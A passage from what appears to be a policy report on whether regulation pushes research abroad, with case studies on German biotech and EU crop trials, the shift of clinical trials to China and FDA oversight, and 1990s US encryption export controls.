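Rather than move the plant abroad, Hoechst waited more than a decade and then made genetically engineered human insulin in Frankfurt, where it had made insulin from animal organs for generations. Its American competitor Eli Lilly had been selling genetically engineered human insulin since 1982, so lost opportunity made up much of the cost of the delay for Hoechst. The case is closer to expansion by foreign rivals than to relocation. The court's order did not cover insulin made in other countries.

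### German companies' research in the United States

While Hoechst waited, it and the other two large German chemical companies, BASF and Bayer, were doing research in the United States. German critics of regulation took this as proof that the rules were driving research abroad, but the dates suggest that much of this American research would have happened without them.

In 1981, before the dispute over its insulin plant began, Hoechst agreed to pay Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston about $70 million over ten years for a new department of molecular biology. The deal gave Hoechst access to a field in which American universities were far ahead, and its scientists could train in the department. Bayer had already bought two American companies, Cutter Laboratories in 1974 and Miles Laboratories in 1978. Cutter's site in Berkeley later became Bayer's centre for making genetically engineered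 proteins. BASF opened its site in North Carolina's Research Triangle Park in 1986, according to BASF (2012), and used it for insecticide research as well as biotechnology.

The strongest candidate for a move abroad to escape regulation is a biotechnology research company that BASF set up in Massachusetts around 1990, when German law was at its most uncertain. But the choice of Massachusetts suggests that BASF wanted more than looser rules, because the state had some of the strictest local DNA rules in the United States. It also had some of the country's best biologists and many potential partners.

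The science and the market therefore explain why German companies did research in America at all, and German rules may explain why some projects went there sooner or grew larger. No one can calculate how much each contributed without knowing which projects the companies would have kept in Germany under a clearer law. A fair test would compare the German companies with Swiss or British ones, which also bought American laboratories in these years but did not face the German courts.

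### The fall in EU crop trials

Rules on genetically modified crops affected a later stage of the work. A company can study modified plants in a closed greenhouse, but it has to grow them outdoors to find out how they perform on a farm. A 1990 EU directive required anyone planning such a field trial to get permission from a national authority. Selling the seed for cultivation required a separate approval that covered the whole EU.

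In the late 1990s the EU stopped granting new commercial approvals, and in 1999 several governments said they would block them until stricter rules were in place. Field trials remained legal, but their number collapsed, according to figures from Germany's Robert Koch Institute reproduced by GMWatch (2002), a campaign group opposed to genetic engineering.

| First year of release | Applications for releases in the EU |
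|---|---:|
| 1992 | 54 |
| 1994 | 170 |
| 1996 | 245 |
| 1998 | 251 |
| 1999 | 248 |
| 2000 | 145 |
| 2001 | 70 |
| 2002 | 49 |

The European Commission's researchers got slightly different figures, with requests falling 76% from a peak of 254 in 1998 to 61 in 2001, and an estimated 33 in 2002. The United States had 900 to 1,100 notifications a year at the time, according to GMWatch's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, a copy of a report in *Nature Biotechnology*.

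Companies had little reason to test a crop they might never be able to sell. In the Commission's survey, two-thirds of large companies said they had cancelled at least one project. The main reasons were the unclear legal situation, low public acceptance and an uncertain market. These reasons are hard to separate, because governments blocked approvals partly in response to public opposition, and that opposition would have hurt sales even if the crops had been legal.

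Large and small companies seem to have responded differently. Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* reports the study's finding that large companies moved research, field trials and commercial launches out of the EU, while small and medium-sized companies stopped innovative work in plant biotechnology. According to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*, multinationals ran 65% of the trials, smaller companies ran only 6%, and universities and other public bodies ran most of the rest. Most trials were therefore run by organisations that could move them. But projects cancelled in Europe were not necessarily restarted elsewhere, and the study's published summaries do not include a count of those that moved.

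American trial numbers cannot show whether European trials moved to the United States. Europe lost about 190 trials a year between 1998 and 2001, which is roughly the difference between a high and a low year in the United States, so the American total might not have looked unusual even if all of them had moved there. Allmark (2025), a student thesis that compares the two systems, concludes that EU rules led private research to relocate and contrasts the European decline with steady American activity. That steadiness is weak evidence of relocation, because one would expect it if American companies had carried on as before.

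The Commission's researchers expected trials to surge once the EU had new laws on labelling and tracing modified crops, but no surge followed, even after the EU began approving products again in 2004. The European Commission (2016) counted 2,244 trial notifications since 1991, only 431 of them under the directive that replaced the 1990 one. Testbiotech (2026), another group critical of the technology, finds that organisations now submit very few applications for trials of conventional transgenic crops. By the time the law became clearer, companies had built their breeding programmes around the American market, and many European governments still opposed cultivation.

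The restriction protected the environment within the EU whether a company moved its trial abroad or abandoned it. The main environmental fear was that modified plants would spread or cross with others nearby, and a trial in Iowa does not expose a Belgian meadow to that risk.

### BASF's move to North Carolina

The best-documented departure came in January 2012, when BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant-biotechnology subsidiary, BASF Plant Science, from Limburgerhof in Germany to Research Triangle Park. GMWatch's *BASF moves GM division out of Europe* (2012) reproduces the announcement. Of the 157 jobs in Limburgerhof, 11 were to stay. BASF would also close its sites in Gatersleben, Germany (57 employees), and Svalöv, Sweden (six employees).

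BASF planned to transfer a total of 123 positions to its other plant-science sites, mainly in North Carolina, and to cut another 78, which would leave Europe with 140 fewer positions. If all 78 cuts were in Europe, about 62 jobs, on balance, would have moved out of Europe, or roughly 7% of the subsidiary's workforce of about 840. Some of the other transferred positions presumably went to the European laboratories that BASF was keeping.

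Those laboratories did the basic research. BASF said it would strengthen its research in Berlin and Ghent, Belgium, because both cities had excellent scientists and universities, even though conditions for growing the crops in Europe were "unfavorable". The Ghent operation had about 145 employees in October 2013, and BASF (2013) still listed three European research sites, including Limburgerhof. BASF could look for useful genes at these laboratories and develop the resulting maize or soybeans for farmers in the Americas.

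BASF abandoned most of its European products. It stopped developing a blight-resistant potato, several potatoes grown for industrial starch and a wheat resistant to fungal disease, because it had intended them only for European farms. At first it continued with the pending potato applications, but a year later BASF (2013) announced that it would drop those too. Moving to North Carolina could not have saved these projects, since EU approval rules applied to a potato planted in Germany wherever its developer was based.

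A count of the jobs that moved therefore leaves out the products BASF abandoned, which reduced the activity worldwide, and the research that stayed, which still contributed to genetically modified crops for other continents. Europe also kept importing large quantities of such crops, as Allmark points out, so European customers helped pay for crops that European farmers could not grow.

When BASF announced that it was leaving, it blamed a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians. ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012) quotes the subsidiary's president, Peter Eckes, as citing both the "socio-political climate" and "the regulatory conditions". When the company expanded its North Carolina site, an executive said instead that it wanted to be closer to its main markets and partners. UCAB's *BASF addresses role of innovation for agricultural sustainability* quotes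 him and also reports that the whole BASF group, including chemicals and other businesses unaffected by crop rules, planned to do half its research outside Europe by 2020.

These explanations overlap, because the main markets were in the Americas partly because of European rules. But American farmers also planted far larger areas of maize and soybeans, and BASF Plant Science had been working in North Carolina since 1998. The rules explain well why BASF gave up on crops for Europe, but only partly why it moved Plant Science's headquarters to North Carolina.

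Later cuts suggest that regulation does not explain every lost job. In February 2016, BASF (2016) announced that it would eliminate about 350 of its roughly 700 positions in plant-biotechnology research and development, including 180 in Europe and 140 in North America. It wanted to end projects with very high technical difficulties. North America, with its more permissive rules, lost as many positions as Europe had lost in 2012.

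### Gene-edited crops and the new EU law

Gene editing can make a small change at a chosen point in a plant's DNA without leaving genes from another species in it. The most common tool for this is CRISPR, introduced in 2012. Some of these changes could also arise in nature or through conventional breeding. In July 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that organisms made with new mutagenesis techniques, such as gene editing, fall under the existing law on genetically modified organisms. A breeder of edited wheat would therefore need the same kind of approval that had discouraged companies from developing modified crops for Europe.

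The ruling's effect on investment is hard to measure because gene editing was too new in 2018 to have an established trend for comparison, and companies had already moved much of their crop development elsewhere. Testbiotech's *Field trials of plants derived from new genetic engineering* counts about 60 authorised trials of such plants in the EU since 2016, many of them with potatoes and maize. This is small compared with the 250 applications a year of the late 1990s, but the count covers years before and after the ruling and does not estimate what would have happened without it.

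Britain, which has left the EU, offers a rough comparison because it relaxed its rules for gene-edited plants in 2023. Testbiotech reports that field trials there have since increased. This suggests that researchers respond to easier rules, although they could have been testing plants they already had in British greenhouses. The increase would count as relocation only if some of the trials would otherwise have taken place in the EU.

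The EU has now changed course. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved a new regulation by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). It divides plants made with "new genomic techniques", which include gene editing, into two categories:

- Category 1 covers plants with limited changes that could also have come from conventional breeding. Once the authorities have verified this, breeders can treat them much like ordinary plants, though they must label the seed.
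- Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes. Developers still need a risk assessment and authorisation, and national governments can prohibit cultivation.

Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot qualify for category 1 (The Brussels Times, *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*). Those traits account for much of the commercial success of genetically modified crops in the Americas, so the reform gives companies less reason to bring that part of their business back. The reform also provides no new route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*).

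According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old rules cover gene-edited plants until then. The Commission still has to write the detailed procedures for verifying category 1 plants.

Opponents are also trying to overturn the law. Slovakia has challenged it at the Court of Justice (GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, September 2026). Eight companies and four farming associations have together asked the EU's General Court to annul it, arguing that pollen from category 1 plants will contaminate crops that farmers sell as free of genetic engineering (taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen*). A company deciding in late 2026 where to develop a gene-edited crop therefore still has to consider that the easier European rules may never apply.

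## Clinical trials that moved out of the United States and Europe

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell to Americans, and it accepts evidence from trials in other countries. A company can therefore move only its human trials abroad and keep its headquarters, laboratories and American customers. Testing a modified crop abroad, by contrast, did not help a company sell it to European farmers, because the EU had largely stopped approving such crops for cultivation.

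### How a company moves only its human trials

Companies normally test a drug on people in three phases. In Phase 1 they give it to a small group, usually healthy volunteers, to check its safety and find a dose. In Phase 2 they look for benefits in patients with the disease, and in Phase 3 they test safety and effectiveness in a larger group.

Before starting a clinical trial in the United States, a company must send the FDA an Investigational New Drug application (IND), which describes the planned trial, the people running it and the protections for participants. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA halts it. Companies need an IND because federal law bans shipping unapproved drugs between states without an exemption, which the IND provides. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Challenges to FDA’s Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010) explains that this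 law does not extend to foreign countries, so a trial held entirely abroad does not need an IND.

A company that runs a trial abroad follows the host country's rules and often hires a contractor there to run it. Afterwards it sends the results to the FDA, either to support an IND for a later American trial or as part of an application to sell the drug.

The law firm Foley Hoag's *When FDA Oversees Trials Overseas* (2026) summarises the FDA's conditions for accepting results from foreign trials. The trial must have followed good clinical practice, an international standard for protecting participants and keeping reliable records. An independent ethics committee must have approved it in advance, participants must have given informed consent, and the FDA must be able to check the data on site. A company that wants approval on foreign data alone must also show that the results apply to American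 patients and medical practice.

The requirement to file an investigational new drug application (IND) applies to trials run in the United States, so a company can avoid it by testing abroad. But the company needs approval to sell the drug in the United States wherever the testing was done, and can avoid that requirement only by giving up the American market.

### How many trials take place abroad

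In the mid-2000s, most trial sites were still in North America. *Trends in the globalization of clinical trials* (Thiers, Sinskey and Berndt, 2008) put the region's share at 56%, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Weekly comment* (2008). North America had 62% of early-phase trials. Eastern Europe, Latin America and Asia had a disproportionate share of the large trials that confirm a drug works. In 2009, Seth Glickman and colleagues reported that the 20 largest American drug companies were running a third of their trials entirely at foreign sites.

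In a 2010 report, the inspector general of the US health department examined the drugs and biologics (products such as vaccines) that the FDA approved in the 2008 fiscal year. Of the 121 applications with enough information, 97 contained foreign data, including 10 that contained only foreign data. The inspector general also counted participants, sites and inspections in the 193 trials with complete records.

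| | United States | Abroad |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants | 67,169 | 232,532 |
| Trial sites | 5,459 | 6,485 |
| FDA inspections | 102 | 45 |
| Inspections as a share of sites | 1.9% | 0.7% |

The 78% share of participants abroad is misleadingly high because one Swedish trial enrolled almost 83,000 people. For drugs other than biologics, the foreign share was 57%.

China has grown fastest since then. It accounted for less than 8% of the world's trials in 2010 and was starting more than 5,000 a year by 2024, according to *From Free Rider to Innovator* (Barwick, Xia and Xia, 2026). Its share depends on which trials are counted. RealClearHealth's *China’s Clinical Trial Boom, U.S. Slow Path* (2026) gives China 30% of new commercial trials in 2024, up from 8% in 2013, and the United States 35%. Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials* cites an FDA figure that puts China at 39% of all registered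 trials in 2024. This share is probably higher because registers also include trials by hospitals and universities. In July 2026, BioSpace's *Summit, Merck must navigate new regulatory terrain in China-first cancer landscape* reported that China was hosting more trials than any other country and that its lead was widening.

A study described in Georgetown University's *Over the Past Decade, Early-Stage Drug Innovation Shifted Toward China* (2026) found that the share of early-stage drug programmes originating in the United States fell from about 48% in 2015 to 37% in 2025, while China's share rose from 8% to 32%. But the worldwide total grew from 10,417 programmes in 2015 to 18,999 in 2024, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas*. The number of American programmes therefore rose from about 5,000 to about 7,000, even though the American share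 fell.

The FDA says the United States has lost about 10% of its global share of Phase 1 trials since 2015. This could mean a tenth of its share or ten percentage points, but either is much less than China has gained.

### Why companies test abroad

Companies have several reasons to test abroad that are unrelated to American regulation. Trials cost less in many countries, and some governments want local trials before approving a drug. In countries where fewer patients have had the latest treatments, researchers can more easily find people whose earlier drugs won't obscure the effect of the new one. According to the FDA, China's large number of such patients can make recruitment two to three times faster than at American sites.

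*Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation* (Bollyky, 2026), testimony to a congressional subcommittee, argues that the FDA enabled the shift to foreign trials in 2008, when it amended its rules to accept data from trials conducted without an investigational new drug application (IND) if they followed good clinical practice. But the shift began earlier, because the products approved in the 2008 fiscal year had been through trials well before the amendment could have had much effect.

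The inspector general's other findings also suggest that companies did not initially go abroad to avoid the FDA. Western Europe, which was neither cheap nor lightly regulated, had 60% of the foreign sites. Between 1998 and 2008, the foreign share of investigators working under INDs more than doubled. Their trials had gone through the FDA's review, so companies cannot have used these investigators to avoid it. *Are Clinical Trials Becoming More Global*, in Applied Clinical Trials, calls the FDA database behind this trend seriously limited, so the exact size of the increase is doubtful.

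In the mid-2000s, the trials disproportionately run abroad were the large, late-stage ones, for which recruitment and the cost per patient matter most. American officials now worry mainly about Phase 1 trials. These need few patients, so the work required before the first dose accounts for more of the total time and cost, and regulation is a more plausible reason to move them abroad.

Estimates of the time saved vary considerably. The FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) says that Phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States and nine months in China. Bollyky estimates that early trials in China are three to five times faster and cost a third to a half as much. A BioSpace opinion article, *FDA must ensure American patients can access new and experimental drugs*, cites industry figures that trials there are about 50% faster and 30–40% cheaper. All three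 sources argue for changes to American policy, and the industry would benefit directly from lighter rules.

The FDA's 30-day review of an investigational new drug application is too short to explain a difference of many months. China's regulator takes longer. Its usual limit is 60 working days, and even its new fast track for innovative drugs takes 30 working days.

Preparing for the review is a bigger burden. Karim Mikhail, the acting head of the FDA's biologics centre, writes that companies are unsure what the agency needs for a first trial and submit too much because they fear it will halt the trial. Jake Becraft, chief executive of the American biotechnology company Strand Therapeutics, says in Fierce Biotech's *A concerted industry-government effort* that his company spent more than $20 million before its first trial could start. He blames manufacturing standards that treat a Phase 1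 drug almost as if it were ready for commercial launch. He wants those standards relaxed, but his complaint is consistent with Mikhail's account.

Some of the delay comes after the FDA has finished its review. Hospitals' ethics boards must approve the trial, lawyers must negotiate contracts with each site, and doctors must find patients. An easier IND process would do little to keep a company that goes abroad to avoid these delays, because they come from the American medical system as a whole.

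### Rule changes in Australia, Europe and China

Changes in other countries' rules are a better test of how much regulation matters. Since 1991, Australia has let companies begin most trials after getting an ethics committee's approval and notifying the national regulator, which does not review the data beforehand. Companies can give the first dose within five to six weeks.

Australia also offers a tax rebate of 43.5% on research spending, so its popularity is weak evidence that the notification scheme itself attracts trials. A small company with no profits might go there for the rebate even if approval took as long as in the United States. Trial numbers from just before and after 1991 would be better evidence, because the current rebate began only in 2011.

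The EU made trials harder to start. Under a 2001 directive that national governments had to apply from 2004, a company needed approval from a regulator and an ethics committee in each country where it wanted to run a trial. The European Commission later reported that applications fell by 25% between 2007 and 2011, from more than 5,000 a year to about 3,800. The average wait before a trial could start nearly doubled, to 152 days.

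The longer wait is good evidence that the directive was a burden, but the fall in applications is harder to interpret. The EU's trial database opened only in 2004, when the directive took effect, so there is no comparable earlier count. The fall also came during a financial crisis, and a count of European applications does not show whether a company moved a trial to India or cancelled it.

In 2014 the EU adopted a regulation to replace the directive. It allows one application for several countries, but it took effect only in January 2022. According to figures commissioned by the European drug industry's trade association, Europe's share of commercial trials fell from 22% in 2013 to 12% in 2023. The old directive applied for most of that decade, so the fall is weak evidence of the new regulation's effect. China's share rose by about 20 percentage points over roughly the same period, which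 would have reduced Europe's share even if European companies had moved no trials abroad.

China made trials easier to start and produced much better evidence. In 2015 it began letting foreign companies include Chinese sites in international trials and started to clear a backlog of applications. In 2017 it joined the international body that sets standards for drug trials. Starting in 2018, its regulator cut approval times from years to months, then weeks.

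Barwick and colleagues compared these changes with a 2016 reform of China's national health insurance. The insurer had largely excluded expensive new drugs, but after the reform it agreed to cover many of them in return for price cuts averaging 50–60%. Sales volumes grew so much that companies' revenue from the covered drugs doubled on average, and revenue from cancer drugs rose by 500%.

The insurance reform covered many new drugs for some diseases and none for others, so Barwick and colleagues could compare 332 disease categories. Trials increased most in the categories where coverage had expanded most, and did not increase after 2015 in those where it had not expanded. Faster approval was available for every disease, so if it had been the main cause, trials should also have increased in the categories without expanded coverage.

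Barwick and colleagues estimate that the 2015 approval reform raised the number of trials by about 8%. In cancer, the insurance reform explains 43% of the growth in trials from 2016 to 2024, and accumulated scientific knowledge and the arrival of trained researchers explain another 24%. About a third of the growth is unexplained, and faster approval may have mattered more combined with a larger market than it would have alone. Still, the Chinese market seems to have mattered far more than the regulator's speed.

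Chinese companies account for 88% of the increase in China's private-sector trials after 2015, while the number run by multinationals stayed fairly flat. Most of the growth was therefore not relocation by Western companies. Some of it may be expansion by their foreign rivals. But the trials that China's insurance reform brought about are not leakage, because the reform would have encouraged them whatever the FDA did.

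The 88% figure could miss some leakage. An American company can license a drug that a Chinese company has already tested on people, instead of testing one of its own. The early trial then counts as Chinese, although an American company might have run a similar one at home under easier rules. Chinese companies' licensing deals with multinationals doubled over the period.

### The drug lag after 1962

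In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that a drug works before selling it, and gave the FDA more control over trials. Critics soon complained of a "drug lag", in which new medicines went on sale in other countries years before they did in the United States.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared drug introductions in the United States and Britain from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Some of the drugs available only in Britain were useful and others were not, so the count does not measure how much American patients lost.

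Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas later found that the number of new drugs produced for a given amount of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain between the early and late 1960s. Something other than American law was evidently making drug discovery harder in both countries, but the larger American decline suggests that the 1962 law roughly doubled the cost of a new American drug. Britain introduced milder safety checks in 1964, so the comparison shows the effect of stricter rules compared with milder ones, not with no rules at all.

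A company that wanted American customers had to comply with the 1962 law even if it moved to London, but it could sell a new drug in Britain or elsewhere while it waited for American approval. The law therefore delayed both the risks and the benefits of new drugs for Americans.

### What the FDA can still refuse

The FDA still has strong influence over companies that test drugs abroad because they need the American market. It refused to approve sintilimab, a cancer drug from Eli Lilly and the Chinese company Innovent, which had tested it in China. In 2025 it rejected a new use of Roche's cancer drug Columvi because of weak American data, according to BioSpace's *Clinical Trials Are Increasingly Going Global*.

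Drugs tested in China may still need trials with patients elsewhere. In a Phase 3 trial in China, ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug from the Chinese company Akeso, reduced the risk of disease progression or death by 49% compared with Merck's Keytruda, one of the world's best-selling drugs. Akeso's American partner, Summit Therapeutics, has still tested ivonescimab on patients in North America and Europe. Merck will also need to repeat Chinese results for another cancer drug in a more international group of patients.

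Chinese companies have good reason to comply. Boyang Wang, who runs an investment fund, told BioSpace that the companies struggle to earn enough without the American market, so they sell part of their rights to multinationals that can give them access to it.

The FDA's power to refuse a product has led some companies to move late-stage trials back to Western patients. It has much less effect on Phase 1 trials, because a company can do its first tests in China or Australia and still have years to collect American data before applying for approval.

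### What the FDA no longer sees

When a company starts a trial under an investigational new drug application (IND), the FDA can object to the plan before anyone takes the drug. Without an IND, the agency may learn of the trial only when the company submits the results. By then, as Bollyky points out, participants have already had the treatment and any harm to them may be irreversible. Only about 10% of drug projects reach approval, and if a company abandons a drug, the FDA may never learn of a trial run without an IND.

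The FDA can inspect foreign sites afterwards, but it seldom does. Bollyky cites a study of 2,732 inspections between January 2016 and July 2023, of which 2,541 took place in the United States and 20 in China. During this period, China overtook the United States in the number of trials registered each year.

The FDA's oversight of trials in Peru is a well-documented failure. Trials of products that the agency approved in fiscal year 2008 enrolled 13,628 people there, the fourth-largest number of any country. The FDA approved the products without inspecting any of the Peruvian sites. This does not show that anyone in Peru was harmed or that the data were wrong.

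The FDA sometimes tries to inspect a trial site abroad and cannot get in. In November 2026 the congressional Select Committee on the CCP publicised an excerpt from a book about American dependence on Chinese medicines, under the title *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital* (2026). The committee campaigns against that dependence, but the FDA does lose its main way of checking a trial's data when it cannot enter the site.

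Poor oversight can also put participants at risk. BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge* reports three deaths in separate gene therapy trials in China. The deaths do not prove that Chinese supervision was at fault, since patients have also died in gene therapy trials under the FDA's supervision, including 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger in Philadelphia in 1999. To compare the risks, researchers would need death and injury rates for similar trials in China and the United States.

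That relative risk also depends on whom the rule is meant to protect. Americans who buy the drug are mainly endangered by unreliable data, and the FDA can reduce that danger by demanding more evidence. But the trial itself can harm volunteers in Lima or Shanghai, and the FDA cannot undo that harm by later refusing to approve the drug.

### American efforts to bring early trials home

The US government has recently tried to make early trials easier to run at home and foreign data harder to use. On 23 June 2026 the health department announced Operation TrialBlazer, reforms meant to persuade companies to start trials in the United States (Gardner, 2026, *HHS, responding to China’s rise, moves to fast-track early drug research*). The FDA hopes to cut Phase 1 timelines by six to 12 months (Fierce Biotech, *Federal health agencies unveil plan to speed up phase 1 clinical trials*).

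The FDA formally announced a pilot programme on 15 September (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). It pairs companies with research institutions that help them prepare an investigational new drug (IND) application, and it lets companies submit the application in parts and get comments on each one. The pilot keeps the 30-day review, which is sensible if most of the delay comes from preparation. Bollyky doubts that the reforms go far enough, because they do not fully address understaffing at the FDA. The centres that review drugs and biologics have lost 18% and 16% of their staff, respectively, since the start of the 2025 fiscal year.

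The FDA has also proposed to halve its application fee for drugs with a US-based Phase 1 trial that starts after 1 October 2027, which would save a company about $2.3 million. This is a weak incentive because a company pays the fee only when it applies to sell the drug, and most drugs never get that far. If a drug has a one-in-ten chance of reaching that stage, the discount is worth about $230,000 to a company choosing where to hold its first trial. Strand spent $20 million before it could begin its own.

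In its report on the FDA's 2027 budget, a U.S. House committee raised the idea of banning the use of Chinese data to support an investigational new drug (IND) application, and told the agency to study a notification scheme like Australia's. Two members of Congress separately asked the FDA to reject data from any Chinese site that the agency had not recently audited.

The FDA has so far chosen closer scrutiny over a ban. Four senior officials wrote in the FDA's *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* (September 2026) that foreign sites are harder and more expensive to inspect, especially without warning. The agency plans more foreign inspections, including of Phase 1 trials, according to Mondaq's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil And Oversight Tools On Global Clinical Trial Data*. It also intends to publish more of its inspectors' findings.

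The FDA has been stricter about American trials that depend on Chinese laboratories. In June 2025 it stopped clearing trials that would send patients' living cells to China for genetic engineering. These trials treat patients in the United States, so they need an investigational new drug application (IND), which lets the FDA stop them before they start.

Refusing Chinese data would let the FDA influence foreign research from the first human trial, not only when a company seeks to sell the drug in the United States. But it would affect only companies that need the data for an American application, and it might not bring their trials back to the United States. The opinion article in BioSpace predicts that without a faster American process, the work would move to Europe. That would still improve oversight, because the FDA inspects more trials in Europe than in China and has agreed to share inspection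 information with the EU's drug regulator.

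## Encryption software under US export controls in the 1990s

Under US export controls in the 1990s, a company needed a licence to export strong encryption software, but anyone could make or sell it in the United States or import it. A company that wanted to sell one strong product worldwide therefore had a reason to write it in another country. The FDA has some influence over foreign drug trials because companies need American customers, but the encryption controls gave the government no similar influence over software written abroad.

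Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government wanted to keep strong encryption away from the foreign governments and groups whose messages its intelligence agencies intercepted. Here, leakage means strong encryption that foreign users got from other sources because American companies could not export it.

### What companies could export

The strength of encryption depends partly on the key's length in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. From 1992, companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if it used 40-bit keys. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study requested by Congress, reports that a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke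 a 40-bit key in eight days on a single $83,000 computer. At that speed, testing every 56-bit key would have taken about 2,700 years.

Companies needed a licence to export stronger encryption products from the State Department, which classed them as munitions. Banks and American-controlled companies abroad could usually get one. In late 1996 the Clinton administration transferred most of the controls to the Commerce Department. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, companies could then export 56-bit software if they submitted a plan for products with key recovery, a feature that lets someone other than the user retrieve the key.

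Many companies responded by weakening the encryption in the products they sold at home. About half of American information technology sales were to foreign customers, and marketing and supporting two versions of a program cost far more than writing the second version. Netscape offered Americans a boxed version of its web browser with strong encryption, but it also put a 40-bit version on the internet, where foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the weaker version because it was easier to get. The export controls therefore reduced the use of strong encryption in the United States, even though it was legal there.

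### RSA in Australia and Sun in Russia

RSA Data Security, an American company that sold encryption components to other software makers, opened a subsidiary in Brisbane in January 1999. Its president, Jim Bidzos, said that moving production offshore was the only way to compete with foreign rivals such as Baltimore Technologies, according to Tech Monitor. American Banker's *Australia Deal Sets Stage for RSA Encryption Parley* reports that the subsidiary's first product was the first RSA product that customers outside the United States could buy with keys of any length.

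RSA set up its Australian subsidiary with the US government's knowledge. *RSA Data Security Adopts New Encryption Export Strategy*, a notice from RSA's law firm, WilmerHale, describes working with the Commerce Department to set it up. According to a newspaper report that Bellovin (1999) passed on to a mailing list in *RSA's Australian deal*, the department required that no American technology or personnel be involved in making the product.

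RSA could not simply send its American programmers to Brisbane, because US export controls could also apply to work that Americans did abroad. A bank told the National Research Council's committee that one US citizen working on its encryption software in England might bring the software under US controls. RSA instead hired two Australians, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, who had already written a free encryption program called SSLeay, and based its new product on their work. RSA brought its investment and brand to Australia, where the expertise already existed. According to a Wired report forwarded to a mailing list in *RSA goes downunder* (Choate, 1999), RSA opened the office both to bypass the export rules and to secure these two engineers. RSA might therefore have wanted to hire them even without the rules.

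In 1997 Sun Microsystems, an American computer company, announced plans to sell strong encryption software written by Elvis+, a Russian company in which it owned a stake. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) names Sun and RSA among the American companies that bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad.

In September 1998 a committee advising the Commerce Department, whose findings Hoffman and colleagues reprint, reported that export controls were pushing many American companies into "cooperative arrangements" with foreign suppliers, in which the American company provided the main program and its partner added the encryption. The committee thought German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli companies had gained skills and business this way. It did not count the arrangements, so their share of the market is unknown.

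### The PGP books

Software could also leave the country without a company setting up operations abroad. Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and someone else posted it on the internet. Although Zimmermann had said nobody outside the United States should download it, federal prosecutors investigated him for possible export violations. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

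The engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with working encryption code printed in it. The department said that he could export the book but not a disk containing the same code. In 1997 Zimmermann's company used this distinction to export a new version of PGP. It published the program's source code as a set of books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and released a working copy. People could download an international version of PGP from sites including a public one at the Australian Defence Force Academy.

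Critics of the rule argued that terrorists could type in the code themselves. According to the National Research Council, officials reasoned that typing in a program takes effort and introduces mistakes, and that several small obstacles together may stop some people. A few copies of PGP abroad did not greatly threaten intelligence gathering, but 20 million might. By that standard the books did limited damage, because corporate customers drove large-scale use and were unlikely to rely on free software without an established company to support it.

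### Foreign companies that filled the gap

The advisory committee's main example of harm to American business was Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. Banks in Germany wanted to offer accounts over the internet, but the American browsers their customers used had only 40-bit encryption. Brokat sold software that added 128-bit encryption. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market, according to the committee. Encryption brought in no more than 10% of its revenue, so the controls had helped it sell products that they did not cover.

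Brokat had never been American, so this is a case of expansion by foreign rivals. Baltimore Technologies, based in Britain and Ireland, sold a similar product and promoted it by pointing out that US export restrictions left browsers and web servers with inadequate security. Data Fellows in Finland and Cybernetica in Estonia also advertised that American rules did not apply to them. The advertising doesn't prove that customers switched for this reason, but these companies evidently thought the controls gave them a selling point.

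### Counting foreign products

Hoffman and his colleagues at George Washington University worked with a research division of Network Associates, an American security software company, to count foreign encryption products, updating a survey that had been running since 1993. They posted requests for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, consulted buyers' guides and trade magazines, and searched the web, which supplied most of the new entries.

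| | December 1997 | May 1999 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Foreign encryption products | 656 | 805 |
| Foreign countries making them | 29 | 35 |
| Foreign companies making or distributing them | 474 | 512 |
| Products from the United Kingdom | 119 | 139 |
| Products from Germany | 76 | 104 |
| Products from Japan | 6 | 18 |

At least 167 of the 805 foreign products used one of five algorithms stronger than the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES). Many of the others used DES, which American companies could by then export under certain conditions. Therefore, far fewer than 805 products probably offered something that American exporters could not.

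The increase of 149 products may also overstate growth. The researchers spent only three weeks on the update and counted products when they found them, which could be well after the products went on sale. Mexico's total rose from one to six because the researchers found five products from a company that had existed since 1996. As more companies put up websites, a web search would have found more products even if nobody had made any new ones.

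Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. This is a reason to be cautious about the survey's interpretation, but others could check whether the listed products existed. The survey is good evidence that encryption was available from many countries, but much weaker evidence that the controls were the cause.

### What a product count leaves out

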